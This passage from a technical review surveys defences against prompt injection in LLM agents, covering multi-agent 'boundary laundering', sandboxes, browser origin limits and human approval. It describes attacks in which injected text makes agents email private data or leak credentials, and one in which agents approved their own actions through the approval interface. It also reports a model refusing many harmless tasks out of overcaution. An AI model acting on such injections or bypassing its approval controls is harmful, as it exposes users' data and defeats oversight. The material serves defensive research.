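The harm depends on which actions the program contains. A program that only reads public pages and writes a spreadsheet can open the wrong page or record a wrong time. A program that can transfer money is more dangerous, but Foerster and colleagues argue that it is harder to steer, because the attacker would have to alter several answers and predict a more specific plan. Their tests left out CaMeL's data policies, which are difficult to apply to clicks. A policy that checks the address before the browser loads a page could still limit where a mistaken click leads.

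### Do fixed plans give up too much flexibility?

A fixed program can handle only the problems that its author anticipated. Piet and colleagues describe a user who asks for "furnture". A program might search for the misspelled word, find nothing and stop, whereas a reactive agent would probably correct the spelling and search again. Some requests can't be fully planned in advance, such as one to read a set of emails and follow the instructions in them.

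A task may depend on what a page contains without requiring a new plan. FIDES's developers classified 43.8% of AgentDojo's Banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks as data dependent, meaning that no single sequence of calls works for all possible data. A request to create a calendar event if an email proposes a meeting fits that definition, yet a program can handle it with one condition. These figures are therefore compatible with Piet and colleagues' finding that no WebArena task needed replanning, since the two studies measured different things.

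Stronger models may also reduce the loss of utility. Foerster and colleagues found that success depended more on the planner than on the model that read the screen. GPT-5 did best of the nine planners they tested, solving 12 of 17 tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that multi-CaMeL tended to lose less utility with more capable models. But a better planner can't supply functions that a website lacks or determine in advance what an unfamiliar page will require.

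Piet and colleagues accept that reactive agents are better for open-ended exploration, for websites that change often, and for jobs that span many sites without suitable functions. They recommend fixed programs as the default, with restricted alternatives when a program fails. The system could stop and report the problem, or write a new program using only an error code and the user's clarification. With the user's permission, it could also switch to a reactive agent that can only read or that needs approval for each change.

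Separating the plan from page content would suit the museum task, where the user can name the sites and the steps vary little. It would be less useful for an agent researching an unfamiliar subject, which has to choose its next source partly from what it has just read. That agent could keep deciding its steps as it reads if the system had no executor or private files. When a system does have an executor, losing some flexibility helps protect it, because Triedman and colleagues' attacks worked by getting agents to improvise a way around a false error.

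## Keeping data and instructions apart when one agent calls another

CaMeL protects an agent by showing its privileged model the user's request but no tool outputs. In a multi-agent system, only the orchestrator gets its request from the user, while each worker gets one from another agent, which may have based part of it on a web page.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that individually secure agents can form an insecure system, because a worker treats its caller's message as its user's instruction. Text that the caller handled as untrusted data then reaches the worker's privileged model as a trusted request. This problem, called boundary laundering, can happen even when every agent runs CaMeL correctly.

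### A leak through three secure agents

In the demonstration, an orchestrator directed a database worker and a notification worker that could send emails and Slack messages. All three agents ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants' details, but a database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The first two agents worked as designed. The database worker's program ran one query and returned the result, which its privileged model never read. The orchestrator's program had the quarantined model summarize that result and passed on the summary. Both programs were the same with and without the injection.

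But the orchestrator's program put the summary inside its request that the notification worker message Julie. The worker's privileged model read the whole request and wrote a program with an extra step, which emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues give no success rate for this attack, but their working example shows that a team of agents can be vulnerable even when each agent is secured.

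Protecting agents individually still stops some attacks. The OMNI-LEAK theft depends on a database agent querying a private table after it reads hostile text. A CaMeL worker finalizes its program before it reads that text, so it can't add the query. The attack failed in all five trials, and the system still answered every ordinary question correctly. Five trials alone are weak evidence, but the design explains why the attack failed.

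### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over

Peters-Gill and colleagues define the systems they study as

M = (A, H, T)

where *A* is the set of agents, *T* is the set of tools and *H* is a hierarchy in the form of a tree. An agent can call the agents directly below it as if they were tools, and each call returns a result. Only the agent at the top deals with the user. Every other agent has exactly one caller, which acts as its user. For the museum task, the orchestrator could be at the top, with a browser agent and a file worker below it.

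Control-flow integrity for the whole system means that a single plan, based only on trusted information, covers every tool call by every agent. A web page then can't add a step to any worker's program, however many agents have passed on its text.

The researchers prove that no such system has this property if it contains at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, even when each agent has the property by itself. The proof relies on an "expressivity assumption" about what users can ask for:

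1. For any tool an agent has, some request leads the agent to use it and return the result.
2. For any two of an agent's tools, some request leads it to use one and then use the other with input that depends on the first result. Both can be the same tool, and calling a worker counts as using a tool.

Because the system is a tree with at least two agents, the agent with the untrusted tool must have a worker below it or a caller above it.

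Suppose the orchestrator has a file worker and opens web pages itself. By the second part of the assumption, some request leads the orchestrator to open a page and then give the worker an instruction that depends on the page. The worker bases its plan on that instruction, so its plan depends on untrusted data.

**The agent has a caller.** Suppose instead that only the browser agent opens pages. The first part implies that some request leads it to open a page and return the text to the orchestrator. The second part implies that some user request leads the orchestrator to send that request, then call the browser agent again with an instruction that depends on the first reply. The browser agent is now planning from text that came from the web, so the problem can arise with only two agents.

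The assumption is easy to accept, since an orchestrator that couldn't use one result in its next request would have little value. But the proof shows only that some request leaves the system open to attack, not how often users make such requests or how often an attacker would then succeed.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

The proof also suggests a solution, which is to let the orchestrator pass on a result without showing it to the next worker's privileged model. Peters-Gill and colleagues built multi-CaMeL, a version of CaMeL that does this. A call to a worker normally contains a single message. In multi-CaMeL, it also contains a set of named variables. The worker's privileged model reads only the message, but the worker's program can fetch a variable's value while it runs.

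Suppose the museum system has a file worker that can create, share and delete files. With CaMeL on each agent separately, the orchestrator's program might include these lines:

```python
hours = web_agent("Read the third museum's opening hours.")
file_agent(f"Save these hours in opening_hours.xlsx: {hours}")
```

In multi-CaMeL, the second call would look like this:

```python
file_agent(
    message="Save the variable 'hours' in opening_hours.xlsx.",
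    variables={"hours": hours},
)
```

If the museum's site has added an instruction to share the user's folder with a stranger, the first version makes it part of the file worker's request. The file worker might then write a program that saves the spreadsheet and shares the folder. In the second version, its privileged model receives only the fixed sentence, and it can write this program without knowing the hours:

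```python
hours = get_variable("hours")
save_spreadsheet("opening_hours.xlsx", hours)
```

The injected text might end up in a spreadsheet cell, but it can't add a step. A false closing time would reach the spreadsheet in both versions.

The orchestrator's model has instructions to put tool results in the variables, but the design doesn't rely on it to comply. The interpreter that runs its program enforces two rules:

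- A message may not depend on any tool's output.
- Variables keep their provenance labels when they pass to another agent.

As written, the first rule applies even to tools that the developer trusts, so an orchestrator that looked up today's date would have to pass it as a variable. The second rule lets a worker's security policies depend on where a value came from. For example, the file worker could refuse to share a file with an address that the browser agent found on a website.

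The first rule is enough for control-flow integrity, although branch steering remains possible. The orchestrator's program and every message in it depend only on trusted information. Each worker therefore plans from a trusted message, and the same reasoning applies to any workers it calls. Replacing each call with the program that the worker writes would produce one large plan for the whole system.

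### Attack rates on MultiAgentDojo

To test multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo into a benchmark called MultiAgentDojo. They divided each suite's tools among two to four workers and put an orchestrator above them. In the Slack suite, one worker handles messages and another handles web pages. The change didn't make ordinary tasks noticeably harder. Across five models, undefended systems completed 71.7% of them on average, compared with 71.0% in the original single-agent benchmark.

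The benchmark has 949 attacked runs for each model and configuration. Of these, 560 come from the Workspace suite and only 105 from the Slack suite, so the results are more informative about email, calendars and files than about web pages. None of the agents had security policies, so the tests measure only the protection of control flow.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
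| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Flash Lite's low undefended rate probably reflects limited ability more than resistance, since it completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks.

Putting CaMeL on each agent stopped nearly all the attacks. The attacks that still succeeded, about five with GPT-4.1 and four with Gemini 2.5 Pro, were all cases of boundary laundering. In one, the user asked the system to send Dora and Eve feedback on their websites. The orchestrator pasted the text of Dora's page into its request to the Slack worker, which sent a malicious link to a third person. The Slack worker reported this, but the orchestrator's program already contained its final answer, so the user learned only that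 the feedback had gone out.

The researchers also published a multi-CaMeL run of the same task with a different injection. The attack failed, and they describe the task as completed. But the privileged model had written the feedback's praise for the "clean design" of Dora's site before any agent opened the site. A task can therefore count as completed on the benchmark even if a user wouldn't be happy with the result.

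These attacks weren't adaptive, so Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as general immunity. The same caution applies to the 0.2% average for CaMeL on each agent. AgentDojo's attacks weren't designed to pass through an orchestrator to a particular worker, and an attacker who knew how the agents were organised might do much better. Multi-CaMeL's zero is better supported because its design blocks this route whatever the attack's wording, provided the interpreter enforces its rules correctly.

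### What multi-CaMeL costs in utility

The researchers measured utility on MultiAgentDojo's ordinary tasks and on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialised workers answer questions about industrial equipment. They left out 29 of AssetOpsBench's 141 tasks, mostly because the data needed didn't exist. A language model judged the other 112. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack:

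| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
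| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On AssetOpsBench, most of the utility loss came from using CaMeL at all. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered utility by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL on each agent lowered utility by an average of 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL by less than one more. The additional effect of multi-CaMeL varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 lost another 16 points, while Flash Lite gained six, though that gain may be due to chance.

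Utility fell further on MultiAgentDojo. Even GPT-5.5 lost about 21 points, although no attack had succeeded against it without CaMeL. A developer using that model would be giving up utility only for protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

Claude Fable 5's results are harder to interpret because it refused many harmless MultiAgentDojo tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues report refusals on 52 of the 97 tasks. That count probably includes every task the model refused in any configuration, since the undefended system still completed 67. On the 45 tasks without refusals, utility was 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL. The researchers suspect that Fable 5 associated the benchmark with prompt injection and became overcautious, in which case it might refuse less in real use.

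Most other failures came from the inflexibility of fixed programs, as in single-agent CaMeL. Some came from workers that couldn't find the requested data and returned similar data, such as data for a different period. In the museum task, a worker asked for this week's hours might return the summer hours, and the orchestrator's program would save them because it had no check for that mistake.

Developers also have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model writes code to handle results it never reads. The researchers consider this a modest, one-time job.

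### Gaps in the interpreter's labels

Single-agent CaMeL can protect control flow without checking labels because its privileged model never receives tool results. Multi-CaMeL must determine whether each message depends on a tool, so a missing label can break this protection.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found several such gaps in CaMeL's interpreter, which multi-CaMeL extends. One involves branches that a program doesn't take. Suppose a program sets a museum's status to "open", then changes it to "closed" if the museum's page announces a closure. If the page announces one, the interpreter runs the change and labels the status as derived from the page. Otherwise, the change doesn't run and the status keeps its trusted label, even though its value still depends on the page.

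Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL has this gap. The damage to control flow may be limited, because the attacker would usually choose between values already written in the program, much as in branch steering. The gap is more serious for private data. Garby and colleagues show how a program could use it to reveal whether an account balance is above a certain amount, despite a policy meant to keep the balance secret.

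They also mention in a footnote that inserting an untrusted value into text makes the result trusted. This could be a bigger problem for multi-CaMeL, because the orchestrator in the job-applicant demonstration passed on the injection this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues respond to two of the paper's criticisms but not to this one. If their interpreter still had the flaw, it could miss the most obvious kind of boundary laundering. The zeros on MultiAgentDojo don't rule this out, because the models may have followed their instructions to use variables.

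Another leak comes from the way CaMeL retries failed programs. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, and the interpreter can't track what each failure reveals because the retry loop runs outside it. Repeated attempts could expose the secret one bit at a time. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak because it doesn't retry.

#### A stronger guarantee

As an alternative, Garby and colleagues propose LLMbda, a small programming language that labels both values and conversations with models. Once a program sends untrusted text to a model, the conversation becomes untrusted, and so does everything the model writes in it afterwards. A program can keep untrusted text out of later steps by having the model read it in a temporary copy of the conversation.

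They proved that untrusted data can't influence a result labelled as trusted, except by stopping the program from finishing. Suppose two runs have inputs that differ only in their untrusted parts, and let μ and ν give the probability of each trusted result in the two runs. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because a program may never finish. The theorem says that some distribution ω satisfies

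μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω

for every result, with a total probability of at most 1. If both runs always finish, μ and ν must be identical. This is stronger than control-flow integrity because it also covers branch steering. The computer program Lean checked the proof, which applies to the interpreter that actually runs the agents.

Real tasks often need exceptions, so LLMbda has an explicit command for treating a piece of untrusted data as trusted, which a reviewer can find in the code. On AgentDojo's Banking suite, a single agent built this way completed 75% of ordinary tasks with GPT-5.2, compared with 67% for CaMeL without policies and 38% for CaMeL with policies. Each figure comes from only 48 runs, so the difference between 75% and 67% may be due to chance.

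Across three models, attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced those instructions.

The same tests also showed that control-flow integrity can give little protection when a plan is too general. A user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions, and the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The program never changed, but whoever wrote the file could choose what it did. Two attacks succeeded this way when CaMeL ran without policies.

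### Teams that aren't trees

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only trees of agents that call one another as tools. If two orchestrators share a worker, Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest treating each orchestrator as the user of a new session. That works only if the worker retains nothing from earlier sessions or keeps their contents away from its privileged model, because those sessions may contain text from the web.

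AutoGen's round-robin team and Google's Agent Development Kit don't fit this pattern, because their workers can send text to one another directly. Agents may also share files, a memory or a task ledger. In such systems, there may be no single point where software can separate instructions from data. The researchers propose that every channel that can influence another agent's control flow should preserve this distinction, and that data should never become more trusted just by moving between agents. They haven't proved that a system can achieve this unless its agents are arranged in a tree.

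*SafeFlow* (2026) copies labels along with every message and every retrieval of stored information. Before an agent runs code, sends data outside or takes another risky action, the software checks the labels on the path that led to that action. If they match a forbidden combination, the software blocks the action unless the task requires the action and the target is authorised. A model can supply evidence for a label but can't remove one by explaining why the action is safe. This approach covers more kinds of agent team than multi-CaMeL does, but the software has to judge what a task requires.

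### Labels in current frameworks and protocols

The experimental version of FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework attaches provenance labels that follow content through tool results and messages. Developers have to turn the feature on, and according to Microsoft's documentation, it works only in Python so far.

The framework's quarantined model answers only once, which is enough to extract facts from a page but not to navigate a website. In its May announcement, Microsoft said that multi-turn quarantined agents were feasible but not part of the release.

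It is also unclear how the framework treats a worker that a developer forgets to label. Unlike the announcement, the documentation now says that unlabelled tool results count as untrusted by default, but it also says that a tool without a label takes the combined label of its inputs. Under the second rule, a browser agent given a trusted request could return a web page's text as trusted. Developers can avoid this by explicitly labelling every worker that reads the web.

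Agents from different companies can exchange tasks through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs. The message format in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* has fields for the sender's role, the content and optional metadata, but none for the content's original source or how far to trust it. The role is "user" for any message from the calling agent and "agent" for a reply. An orchestrator's request is therefore marked as coming from a user, even if some of its text came from a web page.

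A2A messages can hold text and structured data in separate parts, so developers could use them to build something like multi-CaMeL's two channels. They could put labels in the metadata or define an extension that other agents must support. But the receiving agent would still need software that acts on the labels and keeps the data away from its privileged model.

The receiving agent would also need a reason to believe the trust labels. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, point out that each agent in an A2A chain authenticates only to the next one, and the protocol doesn't pass on the identity of the agent that started the chain. A caller also can't inspect how a remote agent produced its answer. An intermediary could remove an "untrusted" label, and the next agent would have no standard way to detect the change.

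A2A agents can sign their agent cards, which describe what they do and where to contact them. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but the caller still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind it (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) notes that even a message from a known, honest agent can contain malicious instructions. This can happen, for example, when a genuine browser agent accurately reports a hostile page. The paper recommends keeping the verified source attached to information after delivery, so that the receiving agent's software can check that source before a sensitive action.

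The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, includes hints about each tool, such as whether it only reads data or has contact with the outside world. A browser agent offered as a tool could use the outside-contact hint to warn callers that its results may contain untrusted content. But the hint applies to the whole tool, so it can't distinguish the hours a museum posts from a visitor's review in the same result. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog stresses that hints don't enforce anything and that an untrusted server can provide false ones.

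Staff at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed adding trust and sensitivity annotations to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The proposal was still a draft in March 2026, and in late November the MCP index did not list it among the accepted or final proposals. Developers who want labels to stay attached to data passed between different companies' agents therefore have to agree on a format and build the checks themselves.

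## Sandboxes, browser sessions and human approval

Models trained to resist prompt injection still follow malicious instructions on some pages, and fixed plans and provenance labels don't suit every task. Developers therefore also limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds. They can restrict the machine that runs its code, the websites and accounts its browser can reach, and the actions it can take without a person's approval.

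### What a container protects

A container is an isolated environment with its own files and running programs. It shares the core of the host computer's operating system, whereas a virtual machine provides stronger separation by running a complete operating system of its own. In Triedman and colleagues' attacks, the executor opened a command line for the attacker. If the executor had run in a container, the attacker would have had access to the container but not to the rest of the user's computer.

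The attacker could still use everything inside the container. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that any setup with network access can leak data the agent can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can change its code. In the museum task, a container wouldn't protect tax records that the user kept in the same folder as the spreadsheet. It also wouldn't protect a cloud account if the container held the password, because the agent could log in and delete the files there.

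Damage can also outlast the container. If a sandboxed coding agent can write to its own settings files, it can leave commands there that run outside the sandbox the next time someone starts the agent.

A sandbox restricts only the parts of the system that run inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but not Claude Code's file tools or connected MCP servers. In a multi-agent system like Magentic-One, putting the executor in a container doesn't limit what the browser agent does on a website.

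### Network allow-lists and short-lived credentials

Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. A misled agent with unrestricted network access could send out any file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

A network allow-list specifies the addresses that programs in the sandbox may contact. The executor in the museum task doesn't need to contact any, since the browser agent has already collected the hours. Other tasks need a few addresses, and data could leak through any of them.

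InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes an allow-list failure. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, ran code in a virtual machine that could contact Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network check let the upload through because the address was on the allow-list, and an entry on the list gives access to every service at that address, including those the developer never meant to use. Anthropic then added a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing traffic and accepts only the access token issued to that virtual machine.

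Developers can also keep passwords and access tokens out of the sandbox. Anthropic reasons that credentials can't leak from a sandbox they never enter (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Claude Code's cloud sessions, for example, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub token and issues more limited credentials for use inside.

When an agent needs a credential, the developer can make it expire soon and restrict it to one job, such as adding a file to a shared folder. A thief then has little time to use it, although a misled agent can still misuse it during the task. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish what the agent is authorised to do.

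Sandbox limits also work when the harmful request seems to come from the user. In an internal test at Anthropic, a phishing message persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A sandbox without the credentials, or without a connection to that address, would have prevented this. Separating trusted instructions from web content would not have helped, because the instruction came from a trusted user.

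### Why an agent can undo the same-origin policy

Browsers isolate websites from one another through the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. It stops a page from one origin (roughly, a website) from reading or changing a page from another. A malicious site open in one tab therefore can't read or change a bank's site open in the next. The policy also applies when one page contains another in a frame, as when a news site displays an advertisement.

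An agent that helps with several sites has to read them all, so it can type data from a bank page into a form on a malicious page. That carries the data across a boundary that the pages' own code can't cross. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore treats each website as a separate trust zone.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how seven browsers with built-in or added agents handle this boundary. They built test websites on separate domains and questioned each agent by hand in January and February 2026. They checked whether it could read embedded pages, other tabs and what the user had typed, act on a page, and remember earlier sites. They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without Agent Mode.

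| Browser | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Reads other sites' tabs | Types into a page at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, no Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | Only after switching to Agent Mode |
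| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The products in the first four rows can both read across sites and act on a page, which is what an attacker needs to steal data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, first with an outer page taking content from a page embedded in it, then with the embedded page taking content from the outer one. The second attack is more realistic, because sites with private data often block other pages from embedding them, while many ordinary pages embed advertisements.

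The same four products could also let one site take actions on another, such as submitting a form. Claude for Chrome had the most power because it could run its own code in any page. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read passwords displayed as dots.

Stealing data this way still requires a successful prompt injection. In a basic test, the researchers asked each agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. A real attacker can't count on the user to make that request, and the researchers didn't try to develop stronger attacks. Their study shows how much damage an injection could do in these browsers, but not how often one would succeed.

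Atlas, Gemini and Comet combined information from different sites in their chat history, which created a risk even without an injection. A fake bank site could leave a false phone number in that history, and the agent might later give the number to a user who asks how to contact the bank.

The researchers gave every company more than 60 days' notice. They considered the responses from Brave, Google and Microsoft thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox's developers hadn't replied when the paper came out, though the University of Washington later listed Perplexity as having declined. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. That advice is based on versions from early 2026, and the companies may have changed their products since.

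### Google's limits on agents in Chrome

Google published a partial solution two months before those tests. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which the main planning model still reads web pages, and so remains vulnerable to injection, but other components restrict what it can do.

Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each task. The agent may read pages from the first list, and may also click and type on those in the second. If a page contains a frame from an unlisted origin, such as an advertisement, the browser doesn't show the frame to the model. The planner can propose new origins, but a separate gating function, which receives no untrusted web content, decides whether they are relevant to the task.

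For the museum task, the three museums' sites could be on the read-only list. A hostile page on one of them then couldn't make the agent open the user's webmail. But if the user also wanted the agent to email the hours to a colleague, the webmail site would have to be on the list of writable sites. The design lets data pass from any readable site to any writable one, so the hostile page could again try to influence the message.

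A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page text, so instructions on a page can't reach it directly. If the user asked for museum hours, the critic could probably catch an attempt to open a bank account more easily than a choice of the wrong museum page, which would look like part of the task.

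To guard against leaks through web addresses, Chrome also uses ordinary code to allow addresses written by the model only if they are known and public. The browser asks the user before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password. The agent itself is meant to ask before it makes a purchase or sends a message.

The first release was simpler than this design because it tracked only the sites on which the agent could act. That may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini could read embedded pages from other origins. They also say it is unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input. Google Cloud's later description of auto browse still includes both the critic and the limits on origins.

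#### Is the same-origin policy the right rule for agents?

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) introduces SOPGuard, which applies the same-origin policy to the agent itself. When the agent tries to send data from one origin to another, the browser asks for approval. In BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, SOPGuard eliminated violations on the paper's own benchmark. Tasks took 2–6% longer, with no significant loss of utility.

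*SPIDES* (2026) argues that the same-origin policy shouldn't be the main rule for agents because it is too strict in some cases and too lax in others. It would block an agent from copying a museum's public hours into an online spreadsheet, which crosses origins but does no harm. In one of the paper's test cases, a direct message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The policy would allow this because the data never leaves the site. Sites that hold both private data and messages from strangers therefore need rules about the data as well as its origin.

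### Why one agent shouldn't have all three powers

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gives a simpler rule that doesn't require tracking each piece of data. An agent becomes dangerous when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then use the untrusted content to make the agent fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

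Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions that can do harm without sending anything, such as deleting a file. Meta recommends supervision, such as human approval, for tasks that need all three properties. In one of Meta's examples, a research assistant can read arbitrary websites and fill in forms if its browser has no logged-in accounts and the assistant receives little private information beyond the user's request.

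An agent can sometimes switch from one pair to another. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its outside connections before it opens private files. Hostile text in its context might still corrupt the answer, but the agent would have no way to send the files to the attacker.

A multi-agent system can break the rule even if each of its agents follows it. Suppose a browser agent has no access to private data, and a file agent can read the user's documents but can't communicate externally. Each has at most two of the properties. But if an orchestrator can pass a web page's instructions to the file agent and the documents' contents to the browser agent, the system as a whole has all three.

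Willison describes a prompt injection attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A web page disguised as an integration guide led Gemini to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. A browser subagent then sent the data to a malicious site. In OMNI-LEAK, a similar attack, one agent read private records and another emailed them.

The rule therefore has to cover everything that agents can pass to one another, including shared files, memory and task ledgers. Starting a fresh session for one worker isn't enough if the orchestrator still has the old page in its context. A design like multi-CaMeL can relax this requirement by controlling what passes between agents, but a developer without such controls should treat the team as a single agent.

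Even then, the rule doesn't address some risks, which Meta says include spam, mistakes by the agent and false information in its answers.

### Magentic-UI asks before risky actions

When a task needs all three powers, developers often have a person oversee the system. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that adapts Magentic-One for this purpose. The user can edit the plan and must accept it before work starts. The orchestrator also needs approval for a new plan, and the browser agent needs approval to visit a site outside the user's allow-list.

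An action guard then checks individual actions in two stages. In the first, ordinary code looks up a label that the developer has given to each type of action:

| Developer's label | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The system asks the user |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether to ask |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The action runs |

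The model in the middle row provides the second stage. Many of a browser agent's most important actions depend on that model's judgement, because the same click can do different things on different pages.

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 24 hostile scenarios, including direct requests for private keys, fake browser updates and prompt injections. None succeeded with the default settings. The researchers then disabled the protections in an experimental version running on GPT-4o. Social engineering, such as the fake update, still failed, but prompt injections got the agents to send out private keys, create a new GitHub access key and search email for one-time login codes. In one case, the agents logged into Magentic-UI's own interface and approved their own actions.

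That last result shows that an agent must not be able to reach the controls a person uses to approve its actions. Together, the tests show that the protections mattered, but not how much the action guard contributed, because the default system also ran in containers and used a fresh browser without the user's logins. Harmful actions could therefore fail even after someone approved them. With only 24 scenarios, the tests can't rule out attacks that succeed occasionally.

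In a separate study, 12 people used Magentic-UI for an hour each. They wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but half thought adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need their approval. Several also found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan when they had requested the change.

### How many actions can run without approval?

Labels on data can reduce the number of requests for human approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose judging a defence by how much human oversight it makes unnecessary. They assume that a person needs to approve a consequential action only when software can't establish that the action complies with the security policy.

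They use two measures. The first is the total number of approvals needed in the tasks an agent completes. The second is the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each:

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v ≤ k) / n

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *v* is the number of actions in a task that fail the policy check. TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks that the agent completes without asking anyone.

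The Microsoft-led team built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid actions that would need approval. These are the results on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
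| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The first two rows give the clearest comparison because they use the same agent. Label checks let it take about a third of its consequential actions without approval. FIDES and Prudentia reduced approvals by over 60%, although those agents also planned differently. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

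Prudentia makes fewer approval requests partly by asking users to endorse content rather than individual actions. If an email lists ten consequential tasks, Prudentia can ask the user once to endorse the email, which the software then treats as trusted, instead of requesting approval ten times. This is less tiring, but endorsing the email also approves any injected task the user failed to notice.

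On WASP, the web-browsing benchmark, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attacks succeeded. The ordinary agent needed an average of one to four approvals per task, and attacks diverted it in 15–61% of runs, depending on the model and site. But the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and the researchers had labelled all user-written text as untrusted. Real websites don't have these labels, and an agent that has to choose its next step from a page's contents would need more approvals.

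The AgentDojo comparison also assumes that a person would stop every harmful action sent to them for approval. But an approval request can mislead them if an attacker has influenced the information it shows.

### Approval fatigue

People who get too many approval requests stop reading them carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

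In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual, but the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

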